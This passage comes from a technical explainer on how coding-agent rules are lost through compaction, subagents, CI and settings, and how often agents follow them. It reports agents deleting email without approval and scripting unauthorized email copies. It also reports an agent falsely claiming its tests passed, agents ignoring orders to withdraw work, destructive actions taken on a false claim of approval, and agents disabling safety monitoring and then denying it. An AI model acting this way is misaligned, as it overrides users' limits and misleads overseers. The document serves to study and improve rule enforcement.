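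Wang and colleagues built a similar inbox and ran 100 sessions with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards a scripted message such as "continue" led it to delete email without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%), very close to Chen's 38%. It did so in only 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary had kept the instruction.

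Unlike the tests that found harm, Santos-Grueiro's 90 trials with five models produced no unsafe actions. However, a trusted policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of those trials, and the tool descriptions still contained hints about the policy. Agents often behave acceptably without a rule because their training or other text in the context leads them to the same behavior, but this is least reliable for a company's own unusual policies.

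Even an accurate summary doesn't guarantee that the agent stays on task. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes an OpenAI training run in which an agent was writing a fitness document but, after an accurate summary, began preparing scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorized address.

### Rules that weaken while still in the context

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. As a conversation grows, the rule makes up a smaller share of the context and is further from the current work. This problem, called dilution, needs a different remedy from deletion.

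*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well agents keep following rules during a long session, using 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each agent read a policy file early in a simulated debugging session and had to write a long incident report between turns 5 and 25. The file contained three requirements, such as including an incident number, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The contexts peaked at about 35,000 tokens, and the harness didn't compact them.

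Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so a monitor that checked only for the number would have missed these failures. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any conversation length.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions weaken and requirements persist, but some of the detailed results don't fit this pattern neatly. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%, while its compliance with the bans on the first person and the word "however" hardly changed. Qwen 3.5 followed the requirement to end each reply with a fixed tag in fewer than half of trials throughout. The ban on bullet points also goes against a strong habit, since they are a natural choice in an incident report.

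All eight rules concerned formatting, which a program can check reliably. Gamage did not test whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken at the same rate. Copying is also a confound, because once an agent has used bullet points, it may be imitating its own earlier replies rather than losing track of the rule.

| | Deletion | Dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Is the full rule in the context? | No | Yes |
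| When does it happen? | At a compaction or when the harness drops old messages | Gradually, as the context grows |
| What does compaction do? | Causes it | May relieve it, if the rule returns in a shorter context |
| What helps? | Keeping the rule out of the text that the harness summarizes | Repeating the rule near the current work |

Compacting earlier would limit dilution and should also improve each summary. Wang and colleagues found that the best summaries kept about 90% of constraints from conversations of 10,000 tokens, and far fewer from conversations of 100,000. But earlier compaction also means more compactions, and each one can lose a rule. When Salle and colleagues lowered the threshold from 380,000 to 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models went from about one or two compactions per run to between 15 and 28.

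### Pinning a rule

Chen's remedy, pinning, is to store the rules separately from the conversation. The harness inserts them word for word after every compaction and checks that they are there. Pinning reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. The agents completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the full context, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

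To identify which rules to keep in context, Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a list of constraints. The list captured over 90% of them. When the researchers appended it to the summary, agents chose the permitted option in 93–96% of two-option tests, up from about 54%. But a list that could still miss nearly one constraint in ten isn't reliable enough for a rule like the ban on production migrations, which the company would do better to pin by hand.

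Pinning can fail in several ways:

- **Unstated rules.** The harness can only pin a rule that somebody has put into words. It can't pin a preference that the agent inferred from a user's reactions.
- **False authority.** A message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and withdrew the rule raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that the conversation couldn't override reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that a full solution needs a trusted route for the operator's instructions outside the model's context.
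- **Lack of space.** The pinned rules themselves may not fit. In Santos-Grueiro's simulations of this problem, ordinary pinning called the model with some of the active rules missing in 25 of 48 cases. When the harness checked the fit first, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. That prevents the agent from acting on partial rules, but it also halts the work until someone shortens the rules or splits the task.

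In Claude Code, the top-level CLAUDE.md already works much like a pinned rule and suits the company's permanent rules. It is a poor place for "Don't push anything until I've reviewed it", because the instruction would reach every colleague's agent once somebody committed the file. The developer can instead run the /compact command before the context fills up, tell it to keep that instruction, and repeat the instruction in the next message. Repeating it helps but doesn't guarantee compliance. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, a reminder right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

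## Getting rules to subagents and to automated sessions

Partway through the refund task, the company's agent may hand some of the work to a subagent. The parent agent has the migration and customer-data rules from the top-level CLAUDE.md, and the developer's request not to push anything before review. The subagent starts with its own context, and how many of those rules it has depends on the type of subagent.

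### What a new subagent receives

As Anthropic documented it in November 2026, an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with:

- its own system prompt, taken from its definition, plus details such as the working directory
- a task message, which the parent model writes
- the instruction files that the main conversation loads at launch, including personal, managed and AGENTS.md files
- the full text of any skills named in its definition, and usually a snapshot of the repository's Git status

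A subagent doesn't receive Claude Code's main system prompt, so it lacks any default from that prompt that a company relies on. It also doesn't receive the earlier conversation or any skill the parent has already invoked. If the parent got the migration procedure from the db-migrations skill, the subagent has to load that skill itself.

Two built-in subagents, Explore (which searches code) and Plan (which researches a change before the agent proposes it), do not load the instruction files. Setting `omitClaudeMd` in a custom subagent's definition has nearly the same effect. A fork inherits the parent's whole conversation, system prompt, tools and model. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code by default lets the model start forks on its own.

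For a session that began at the top of the company's repository, this gives:

| Subagent | Migration and customer-data rules | Cents rule | "Don't push" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, and most custom ones | From the start | When it opens a payments file | Only if the task message repeats it |
| Explore, Plan, and custom ones with `omitClaudeMd` | Only if the task message repeats them | When it opens a payments file | Only if the task message repeats it |
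| Fork | Inherited | Inherited, or when it opens a payments file | Inherited |

For the subagents in the second row, a subfolder's CLAUDE.md still loads when they work with files there. Oddly, this means Explore can pick up the cents rule, which it can't break because it can't write files, while missing the other two rules.

### Is the parent's copy enough?

Anthropic leaves the files out of Explore and Plan to keep research fast and cheap. It says most rules don't need to reach these subagents because the main agent still has the full CLAUDE.md when it reads their results.

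Leaving out an instruction file saves much only when the file is long. In Anthropic's sample session, the project's instruction file took 1,800 tokens, so a search of 30 calls would process 54,000 extra tokens, though caching would make most of them cheap. The company's two prohibitions take about 20 tokens together, or 600 over the same search. The company could therefore leave out the file to save money and still include the two prohibitions at little cost.

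Whether the parent's copy is enough depends on when a violation would happen. The cents rule governs code that the parent will write later, so a parent that has the rule can still write cents even if Explore reports that the refunds table holds decimals. But Anthropic's "full CLAUDE.md" includes only the files that loaded at launch, and in this session the parent hasn't opened a payments file yet. If Explore does all the reading, the cents rule loads in Explore's context, and the parent may plan a new decimal column before the rule loads in its own.

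The migration rule is different, because the parent can't prevent a production migration it learns about from a report. Explore has read-only tools, so the risk is low. But Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also describes subagents that make changes, including an implementation subagent with full editing capabilities. If somebody set `omitClaudeMd` on one of those and left it with shell access, Anthropic's reason would no longer apply. Such subagents load the files by default, so the company mainly needs to look for definitions that turn this loading off.

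A subagent can break the customer-data rule without changing any files. For example, a custom research subagent with a web-search tool could put a customer's name into a query, and the parent agent would detect this only afterwards, if at all.

When a rule must reach one of these subagents, Anthropic advises restating it in the request to delegate. Someone then has to remember to do so every time, including when the model delegates without being asked. The company can write the two prohibitions into the system prompts of the subagents it defines. It can do the same for Explore by defining a project subagent with that name, which replaces the built-in one. The replacement should also load the instruction files, as other custom subagents do.

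### Rules that travel only in the task message

If a developer tells the parent agent, "Don't push anything until I've reviewed it," that instruction exists only in their conversation, so an ordinary subagent gets it only if the parent passes it on. The parent writes the task message even when the developer picks the subagent by typing @ and its name. It might write, "Implement the refund endpoint, run the tests and get the branch ready for review." This describes the job fairly but omits the developer's instruction, and a subagent could reasonably take it as a request to push the branch.

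Salle and colleagues found that compaction summaries lost over a third of the constraints about what to leave alone. That rate may not apply to task messages, but in both cases the model is writing down what someone needs in order to continue the work, and a prohibition is easy to leave out.

Subagents can start subagents of their own, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Each new task message draws on a context that holds only the previous paraphrase. Suppose each message has an 80% chance of keeping the instruction, independently of the others:

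| Layer | Chance that the instruction arrives |
|---|---|
| First | 80% |
| Second | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
| Third | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% |

Rules in CLAUDE.md don't get lost like this, because Claude Code loads the files again for each subagent that receives them. The exception is a chain of subagents that all run without them. For example, if a custom subagent with `omitClaudeMd` starts Explore, Explore doesn't have the rules, and neither does the subagent that reads its report.

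The choice of model can matter too, because a nested subagent normally runs on the model of the subagent that started it. If a developer assigns a reviewer to the small model Haiku and the reviewer starts another subagent, Haiku writes the task message and usually carries out the task as well.

The developer can avoid the paraphrase by starting a fork with the /subtask command, which passes on the original sentence unless compaction has already removed it. A company can also turn nesting off by setting the depth limit to one layer. For scripts, the `--append-subagent-system-prompt` flag adds the same text to the system prompt of every subagent, including nested ones. It works only in non-interactive sessions and doesn't affect forks.

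### Subagent files that Claude Code skips

Putting a rule in a subagent's definition helps only if the definition loads. The file begins with a block of settings between two lines of three hyphens, and the system prompt follows. Some formatting errors make Claude Code skip the whole file with no message in the session:

| Error | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| No name | Treats the file as documentation |
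| Anything above the opening line of hyphens, even a blank line | Treats the file as documentation |
| A name that starts with a hyphen, contains a colon or exceeds 256 characters | Skips it and writes an error to the debug log |
| A name but no description | Skips it and writes the reason to the debug log |
| Settings that aren't valid YAML, the format the block uses | Skips it and writes the error to the debug log |

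Suppose the company defines a payments-worker subagent that has no shell and carries the migration rule in its prompt. If somebody later adds a comment above the first line of the definition, the model can no longer choose payments-worker. It may give the job to the general-purpose subagent, which can have a shell. The developer would still get a working refund feature, so they might not notice the change.

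A smaller mistake, such as a misspelled field name, can be worse because the subagent still appears. Claude Code ignores any field it doesn't recognize, so if someone writes `disallowed-tools` instead of `disallowedTools`, payments-worker loads with every tool it was supposed to lose. Since version 2.1.296, the debug log lists unrecognized fields. `claude plugin validate` finds files whose settings don't parse, but it doesn't flag a missing name. Typing @ lists the subagents, which quickly confirms that payments-worker exists but doesn't reveal the misspelled field.

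### Sessions away from the developer's laptop

Many agent sessions run without a developer present. Some are continuous-integration (CI) jobs, which run automatically when somebody changes the code. Others are programs that a company writes with the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit built on Claude Code. The table shows what these sessions load, as of late 2026.

| Session | Repository's CLAUDE.md | Personal CLAUDE.md | Managed settings |
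|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal on a laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SDK program, default options | Yes | If that machine has one | Yes |
| SDK program, empty `settingSources` list | No | No | Yes |
| CI job with `claude -p` | Yes | If that machine has one | From a file on the machine, or from claude.ai with the right credential |
| CI job with `claude -p --bare` | No | No | From a file on the machine |
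| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Yes | No | From claude.ai only |

#### Programs built on the SDK

A program that uses the SDK without setting the `settingSources` option loads the user, project and local files, including CLAUDE.md, as Claude Code does in a terminal. Readers may still find an older version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Code features in the SDK*, which states that the SDK loads no settings files unless the program requests them through that option. Anthropic introduced that behaviour in version 0.1.0 and later reversed it.

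An empty list turns those files off. Anthropic recommends this for CI and for services with many customers, to keep one machine's personal settings out, but it also removes the project's rules. One application's code always passed an empty list, and a commit that Coveralls (2026) logged in May fixed it "so CLAUDE.md loads again". Versions of the Python SDK up to 0.1.59 treated an empty list as if the program had omitted the option, so they loaded the files anyway.

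Depending on the folder it starts in, a program can load a rule without the hook that enforces it. The SDK looks for CLAUDE.md in the working directory and every folder above it, but Anthropic says it reads the project's settings.json only from the working directory. Suppose the company has a hook at the top of the repository that blocks production migrations. A program that starts in services/payments has all three written rules in its context but not the hook. Subagents can also run without a hook if the program defines it in its own code. According to Anthropic in May 2026, such hooks cover only the main session, whereas hooks from settings files also cover subagents.

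#### Continuous-integration jobs

The command `claude -p` runs Claude Code without a conversation and loads the same context as an interactive session. Adding `--bare` skips CLAUDE.md, skills, hooks, subagent definitions and memory notes, so a job behaves the same on every machine. Anthropic recommends bare mode for scripts and plans to make it the default for `claude -p`. When that happens, jobs that rely on the current default will stop loading the company's rules after an upgrade. The company can prepare by passing the rules with `--append-system-prompt`.

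Automated sessions can also miss rules and hooks that need a person's approval first. A project can link to shared rules files outside its folder, but those rules don't load until a person accepts a dialog in an interactive session, so a CI job on a fresh machine runs without them. Hooks in a subagent's definition also stay off until someone has trusted the folder, and starting a session with `claude -p` doesn't count as trust.

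#### Cloud sessions

A cloud session starts with a fresh copy of the repository on another company's computer. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the session includes everything committed to the repository but nothing that exists only on the developer's machine. If a developer keeps "never touch production" in a personal CLAUDE.md, the agent gets that rule in the developer's terminal but not in a cloud session started from a phone.

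Amazon's coding agent Kiro handles cloud sessions in nearly the same way. It applies the configuration committed under .kiro/ but not the developer's local ~/.kiro folder. Kiro users can also upload supported personal settings to their account, whereas Claude Code users would have to commit those settings to the repository. In both products, a rule for everyone who works on a project belongs in the repository.

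### Managed instructions and managed settings

An organization can try to avoid these differences by managing the rules centrally. Claude Code offers a managed CLAUDE.md for guidance and managed settings, such as a list of forbidden commands, for enforcement, but the two fail in different situations.

According to Anthropic, any session started with CLAUDE.md loading turned off doesn't get the managed CLAUDE.md. This presumably includes bare CI jobs, since bare mode skips CLAUDE.md. The Explore and Plan subagents don't load the managed text either. A custom subagent with `omitClaudeMd` normally still gets it, but if the subagent's definition comes from managed settings, it gets no instruction files at launch.

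Managed settings still apply in a session without CLAUDE.md, provided that they reached the machine. Administrators can install them as a file or device policy, or publish them on claude.ai for Claude Code to fetch. Anthropic describes several sessions that the second route misses:

- **CI jobs with a Console API key.** Developers create these keys in a separate organization from the company's claude.ai account, so the job receives that organization's settings, if it has any. A token from the claude.ai account fixes this, except in bare mode, which doesn't read such tokens.
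- **Other model providers.** If a developer's shell sends requests through a service such as Amazon Bedrock, or to a custom address, Claude Code skips the fetch.
- **First launches.** Without a saved copy, Claude Code can open a session before the settings arrive, and it normally continues if the fetch fails. A CI machine that starts clean for every job is always on its first launch.

Administrators can close the last gap with `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes Claude Code exit if it can't fetch the settings. They have to set it on the machine itself, because on a first launch Claude Code hasn't yet received anything from claude.ai. It doesn't help with other providers, because those sessions skip the fetch and start anyway.

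Cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic can't read files on the developer's laptop, so their rules have to come through claude.ai. Rules set there don't reach Claude Tag, a beta product in which people start sessions by tagging Claude in Slack. Administrators configure Claude Tag through separate settings.

When a company uses both routes, Claude Code by default takes the highest-ranking source that contains any policy and ignores most of what the others contain. Claude.ai ranks above a file on the machine. If the company's file forbids the migration command and an administrator later publishes an unrelated preference on claude.ai, the ban stops applying on every machine that fetches the new settings. Claude Code shows no warning, although its /status command lists the source it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

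Old versions of Claude Code can also leave sessions without some rules. Before version 2.1.281, sessions on Amazon Bedrock loaded AGENTS.md only if a CLAUDE.md imported it. In a repository without that import, two developers could have different rules because one had postponed an update. A managed setting can prevent Claude Code from starting below a chosen version, but it doesn't end a session that is already running.

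## Checking whether a loaded rule is followed

Even if the company closes its coverage gaps and a session in services/payments starts with all three rules in its context, the agent can still break any of them. Sharma points out that nothing in the agent checks whether it followed the rules. Researchers have measured adherence in several ways and found rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the rule, the model, the harness and what they counted as a violation.

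### A marker comment in 1,650 sessions

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code a rule that a program can check: every new or changed function must begin with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so any such comment in the sessions with the rule came from the rule.

The main set of 1,150 sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one web project. About 63% of the functions carried the marker. McMillan varied four features of the instruction files, and none made a detectable difference:

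| Feature | Share of functions with the marker |
|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with two nested files as well | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

The data favour the conclusion that length and contradiction have no effect, but position and number of files could still have an effect of up to about six points. The length result is in some tension with Anthropic's warning that every extra line dilutes the rest, at least for one simple rule in a file of up to 500 lines.

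The task mattered more. Agents marked 71.3% of functions when they built an analytics dashboard and 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar, though both tasks involved a similar number of functions. Only one task consisted of changing existing code, so this doesn't show that agents generally follow rules less often in that kind of work.

Adherence also fell as a session went on. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. If an agent starts with a 75% chance of adding the marker, which is odds of 3 to 1, that rate implies:

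| Function | Odds | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.00 | 75% |
| 11th | 3 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 1.69 | 63% |
| 21st | 3 × 0.944²⁰ ≈ 0.95 | 49% |

The real decline was less regular. It was steep in the dashboard task and absent, on average, in a task that added a login system. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. Agents still marked 55% of the functions after it, so they were applying the rule on and off rather than stopping for good. McMillan noticed the pattern only during analysis, so it still needs to be tested on new data. Each session ran from a single prompt, so these omissions are a separate problem from the violations that follow compaction.

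Compliance is much lower when counted by session than by function. Although 63% of functions complied, 756 of the 1,150 sessions (66%) contained at least one function that didn't. For the cents rule, the company should count sessions, because one refund stored as 19.99 is enough to cause trouble.

### How the wording of a rule changes adherence

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same marker in 86 Python tasks but phrased the rule in four ways. They always put the rule on the last line of the instruction file, and they counted a session as compliant only if every function had the marker.

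| Harness and model | Direct order | Order with a reason | Conditional ("If you add…") | Prohibition ("Never add… without") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In the three pairings where wording made a significant difference, agents followed the conditional version less often than either kind of order. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent first has to judge whether its action meets the condition, and may skip that step. If so, "Store money as integer cents" in the payments folder's own file may work better than a top-level line that begins "In services/payments". Giving a reason made gpt-oss-120b follow the rule more often and Sonnet 5 less often, so no single style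 suits every agent that shares a file.

The 17.3% for prohibitions may not apply to a company's rule such as "Never run a migration against the production database". The tested sentence was phrased as a ban but required the agent to add something, whereas an agent can obey the migration rule by doing nothing. The test also used only one sentence per style, so some of the differences between styles may come from the particular sentences chosen.

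Agents follow other rules almost perfectly. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested whether written guidance could redirect the choices agents make when they extend existing code. Without the rule, agents made the intended choice in none of 60 runs. They made it in all 60 when the rule was in the task description, and in all 60 when it was in the instruction file. In four open-source repositories, a rule in the instruction file raised the count from 0 to 117 of 120. Because adherence was 100% in both channels, comparing them could not reveal whether a channel's rank matters.

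Agents are much less likely to follow a rule that requires them to give up work. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied whether agents follow the conditions that open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. Agents complied when told to run a check or add a disclosure, but none reliably withdrew a contribution when told to, even when given the exact clause. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 such cases. The company's migration rule may similarly require an agent to give up work if it has half built the refund feature and can finish it only by changing the live database.

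### Real rules checked against real commits

A marker comment is an artificial rule. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, instead took rules from the instruction files of 268 repositories and checked them against commits that agents had made there. A language model extracted the rules and wrote a checking script for each. Most rules dropped out along the way:

| Stage | Instructions left |
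|---|---|
| Extracted from 621 versions of instruction files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, actionable and visible in a commit | 6,552 |
| With an accepted checking script | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Part of this split is an artefact, because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still either always or never followed.

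The scripts are a bigger worry, because a manual check of 94 found that only 71.3% worked correctly. A common fault was to treat an example in the rule, such as a particular file name, as a literal requirement. A script with that fault could report a violation in every commit, so agents may have followed some of the "never followed" rules. Many scripts also made the opposite error, reporting compliance when they found nothing to check. The 37.3% is therefore too rough to quote as the share of rules that agents ignore.

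Commits don't show whether an agent ran the linter (a program that checks code style) or a migration from the shell. To check the migration rule, the company needs the agent's command log or the database's own records.

An agent may also comply often because it would have done the same thing without the rule. In *TellOnce* (2026), agents satisfied 31.6% of users' preferences with no written rules and 55.0% with all the rules in context, so the rules added about 23 percentage points. Picking out only the relevant rules didn't help (54.0%), but combining scoped rules with checks while the agent worked raised the rate to 70.1%. In the remaining failures, agents often acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan and then broke it. McMillan also found that when an agent had explicitly acknowledged the marker rule, 28% of its functions still lacked the marker.

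### Obeying the rules and finishing the task

An agent can complete its task but break a rule along the way. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks them against its trace, the full record of its messages and tool calls. They applied it to simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

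Many of those violations were trivial. The most common was sending text to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the prompt forbade but usually changed nothing. Others were serious, such as the seven instances in which o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. A benchmark that checks only the final state of the database counts both kinds as successes.

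Agents can also follow an instruction file without solving more tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from repositories with instruction files, and on 300 tasks from a standard benchmark whose repositories had none. The agents followed the instructions in the files. For example, they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

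Files written by the projects' developers raised success rates by 2.4% on average, and files generated by a model lowered them slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Generated files raised the cost by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Much of the extra cost came from the agents following the files' instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more files. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder, and that people should write only minimal requirements.

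Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories. Pass rates stayed between 53% and 59% whether the agent got no guidance, the whole AGENTS.md or a set of pages to consult. The near misses that Khatri examined came from mistakes in design or logic, which no fact in the file would have prevented. With so few tasks, the study had a 43% chance of missing even a 30-point effect.

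In one of Khatri's repositories, AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per session instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, though its pass rate did not rise. The comparison covers only five tasks, but it illustrates why pass rates are a poor test of whether a file is worth having. The cents rule won't make an agent better at writing refund code, and the company wrote it for a different purpose.

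### Rules that an agent reads too broadly

Following a rule can also make the work worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (October 2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and small programming tasks with hidden tests. One rule required idempotency keys, identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated request and avoid, for instance, charging a customer twice. Another required the agent to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify these keys.

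Three agents followed the task over the idempotency rule, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, followed the rule, and passed 67.7% of the hidden tests with the file, compared with 99.0% without it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests Codex had written itself did pass, but they contained the same misreading as its code.

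Those 11 steps come from only four repositories, and later steps build on earlier code, so they may amount to four misreadings. The hidden tests also reflect Dhuri's view of which rule should take precedence. Codex would have scored best if the study had measured adherence to the idempotency rule. Anyone writing such a file should state when each rule applies and which one to follow when they conflict.

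OpenAI disclosed a more serious case in October 2026. The ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that agents twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be benign over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation. Two incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a test suite should include actions an agent might wrongly treat as permitted by an instruction, as well as actions a rule forbids.

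### Delivery, adherence and enforcement in the Skilder study

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured separately whether a policy reached the agent, whether the agent followed it, and whether anything stopped a violation. They work for Skilder, which sells one of the systems in the comparison, and they tested a simulation of its authorization layer with made-up customer data. They compared three interfaces across six models:

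- a flat list, in which one agent sees every tool from the start
- a coordinator that hands work to specialist agents
- Skilder, in which the agent has to "learn" a role before it can use that role's tools

In the policy scenarios, a customer wants a refund after an outage. The company's policy is to check what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and, if the customer declines, offer a 50% credit. A refund of up to $500 is allowed only after the customer has declined both offers. Every interface supplied this policy through the same tool, and each condition had 30 trials, five per model.

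In one scenario the customer declines the extension and demands a refund, and the agent should now offer the credit:

| Trials out of 30 | Flat list | Specialists | Skilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the policy | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent recorded the credit offer | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| No refund before the customer declined the credit | 29 | 26 | 30 |
| Complete success | 20 | 9 | 19 |

The policy always arrived, so a team that checked only delivery would have found nothing wrong. In most failures, the model missed a step rather than making a forbidden payment. In a simpler scenario about the first offer, models sometimes described the extension to the customer but never called the tool that records it. The specialists may have done poorly because of the handoff, since each works in a separate session, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

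In another scenario, which continues until a refund becomes valid, Stettler and colleagues added a guard to two of the interfaces. The guard is a check outside the model that rejects a refund until the agent has completed the earlier steps.

| Condition | Trials with a premature refund | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Specialists | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Skilder, guidance only | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
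| Flat list with guard | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Skilder with guard | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The guard eliminated premature refunds, but the models still attempted them. It blocked attempts in 8 trials with the flat list and 12 with Skilder, and the agent went on to complete a valid refund in 6 and 8 of those, respectively. An agent that can't recover after being blocked leaves the customer with no refund, which is why Skilder's success rate was no higher with the guard than without it. The flat list did at least as well as Skilder once it had a guard, so the benefit comes from the guard and doesn't require Skilder.

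A guard also enforces only the condition somebody programmed. In another scenario, a customer demanded $1,200 and the agent was supposed to refer the case to a person. With the flat list, agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. Skilder's $500 ceiling held in all 60, but in nine of them the agent violated the procedure by paying a $500 partial refund that the customer hadn't asked for.

The strongest evidence for limiting tools came from a test in which a user claimed to have a manager's verbal approval to delete some accounts. Agents with the flat list carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 trials, compared with 3 for the specialists and none for Skilder, where agents could not access the administrator role. Skilder's extra steps reduced successes on four ordinary tasks, where agents passed 198 of 240 trials, compared with 229 with the flat list. Two of the weaker models, Qwen 3.5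 and Ministral 3, accounted for most of that gap.

### Results that depend on the model version

Averages across models can hide large differences between them. In the refund scenario with the guard, GPT-5.5 succeeded in all five trials under every condition, with or without enforcement. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all five with the unguarded flat list and passed all five with the guard on. A company using GPT-5.5 might see no violations in such a small test, conclude that it doesn't need the guard, and then switch some of the work to a cheaper model that may need it.

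A more capable model doesn't always follow rules more reliably. With identical settings, Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7% of functions in McMillan's study, while the larger Opus 4.6 marked 54.9%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it needed a newer version of Claude Code that turned on a different thinking mode, so the harness may account for part of the increase. In a quarter of its sessions, Opus 4.7 asked a question instead of writing code, and McMillan excluded those sessions from the rate.

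The percentages from older models will go out of date soonest. Sharma, Barke and Zorn's 83% describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gloaguen and colleagues used models no newer than GPT-5.2. Khatri states that the results are specific to Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 and may change with updates. A few patterns, including the penalty for conditional wording and the decline within a session, have appeared in more than one model and are more likely to last than any particular rate.

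A tester may not know which model ran. Dhuri launched Codex without naming a model, so Codex ran its default model instead of the one in the study plan. In 62 cases, Gemini CLI recorded two different models within a single step. The company should take the model's name from the session logs and repeat its tests whenever that name or the harness version changes.

### What a clean set of test runs proves

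To estimate adherence for its own rules, the company can run a small experiment:

1. Write tasks that give the agent a reason to break the rule. A request to fix a typo says nothing about migrations, while a refund feature that needs a new database column does. Use a copy of the database that holds no live data.
2. Confirm in each run that the rule was in the context. Otherwise a coverage gap will look like disobedience.
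3. Run the same tasks without the rule, to see how often the agent complies anyway.
4. Score the files, command logs and database records, and ignore the agent's account of what it did.

Suppose 30 runs with the rule show no violation. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

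(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The agent could therefore still break the rule in almost 10% of such tasks. An easy way to estimate this figure is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One violation in 30 runs raises the bound to about 15%. The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test, run on the same model and harness.

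Counting the wrong unit makes the bound too low. In McMillan's main project, agents without the rule produced no markers in 524 functions, which gives an upper bound of 0.73% by a slightly more cautious formula. But those functions came from 50 sessions, and functions in the same session tend to resemble each other. Counting sessions instead gives a bound of about 6%. The difference hardly matters for a harmless comment, but a company that counted every shell command as a separate test of its migration rule would be too confident that its agents follow the rule.

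Thirty runs may be enough for the cents rule, since a reviewer or an automated test can catch many of the remaining errors before they reach customers. The migration rule needs more, because at the 9.5% bound, a thousand tasks that give the agent a reason to run a migration could produce 95 attempts on the live database. Lowering the bound to one attempt in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs, and the company would have to repeat them every time it changed the model.

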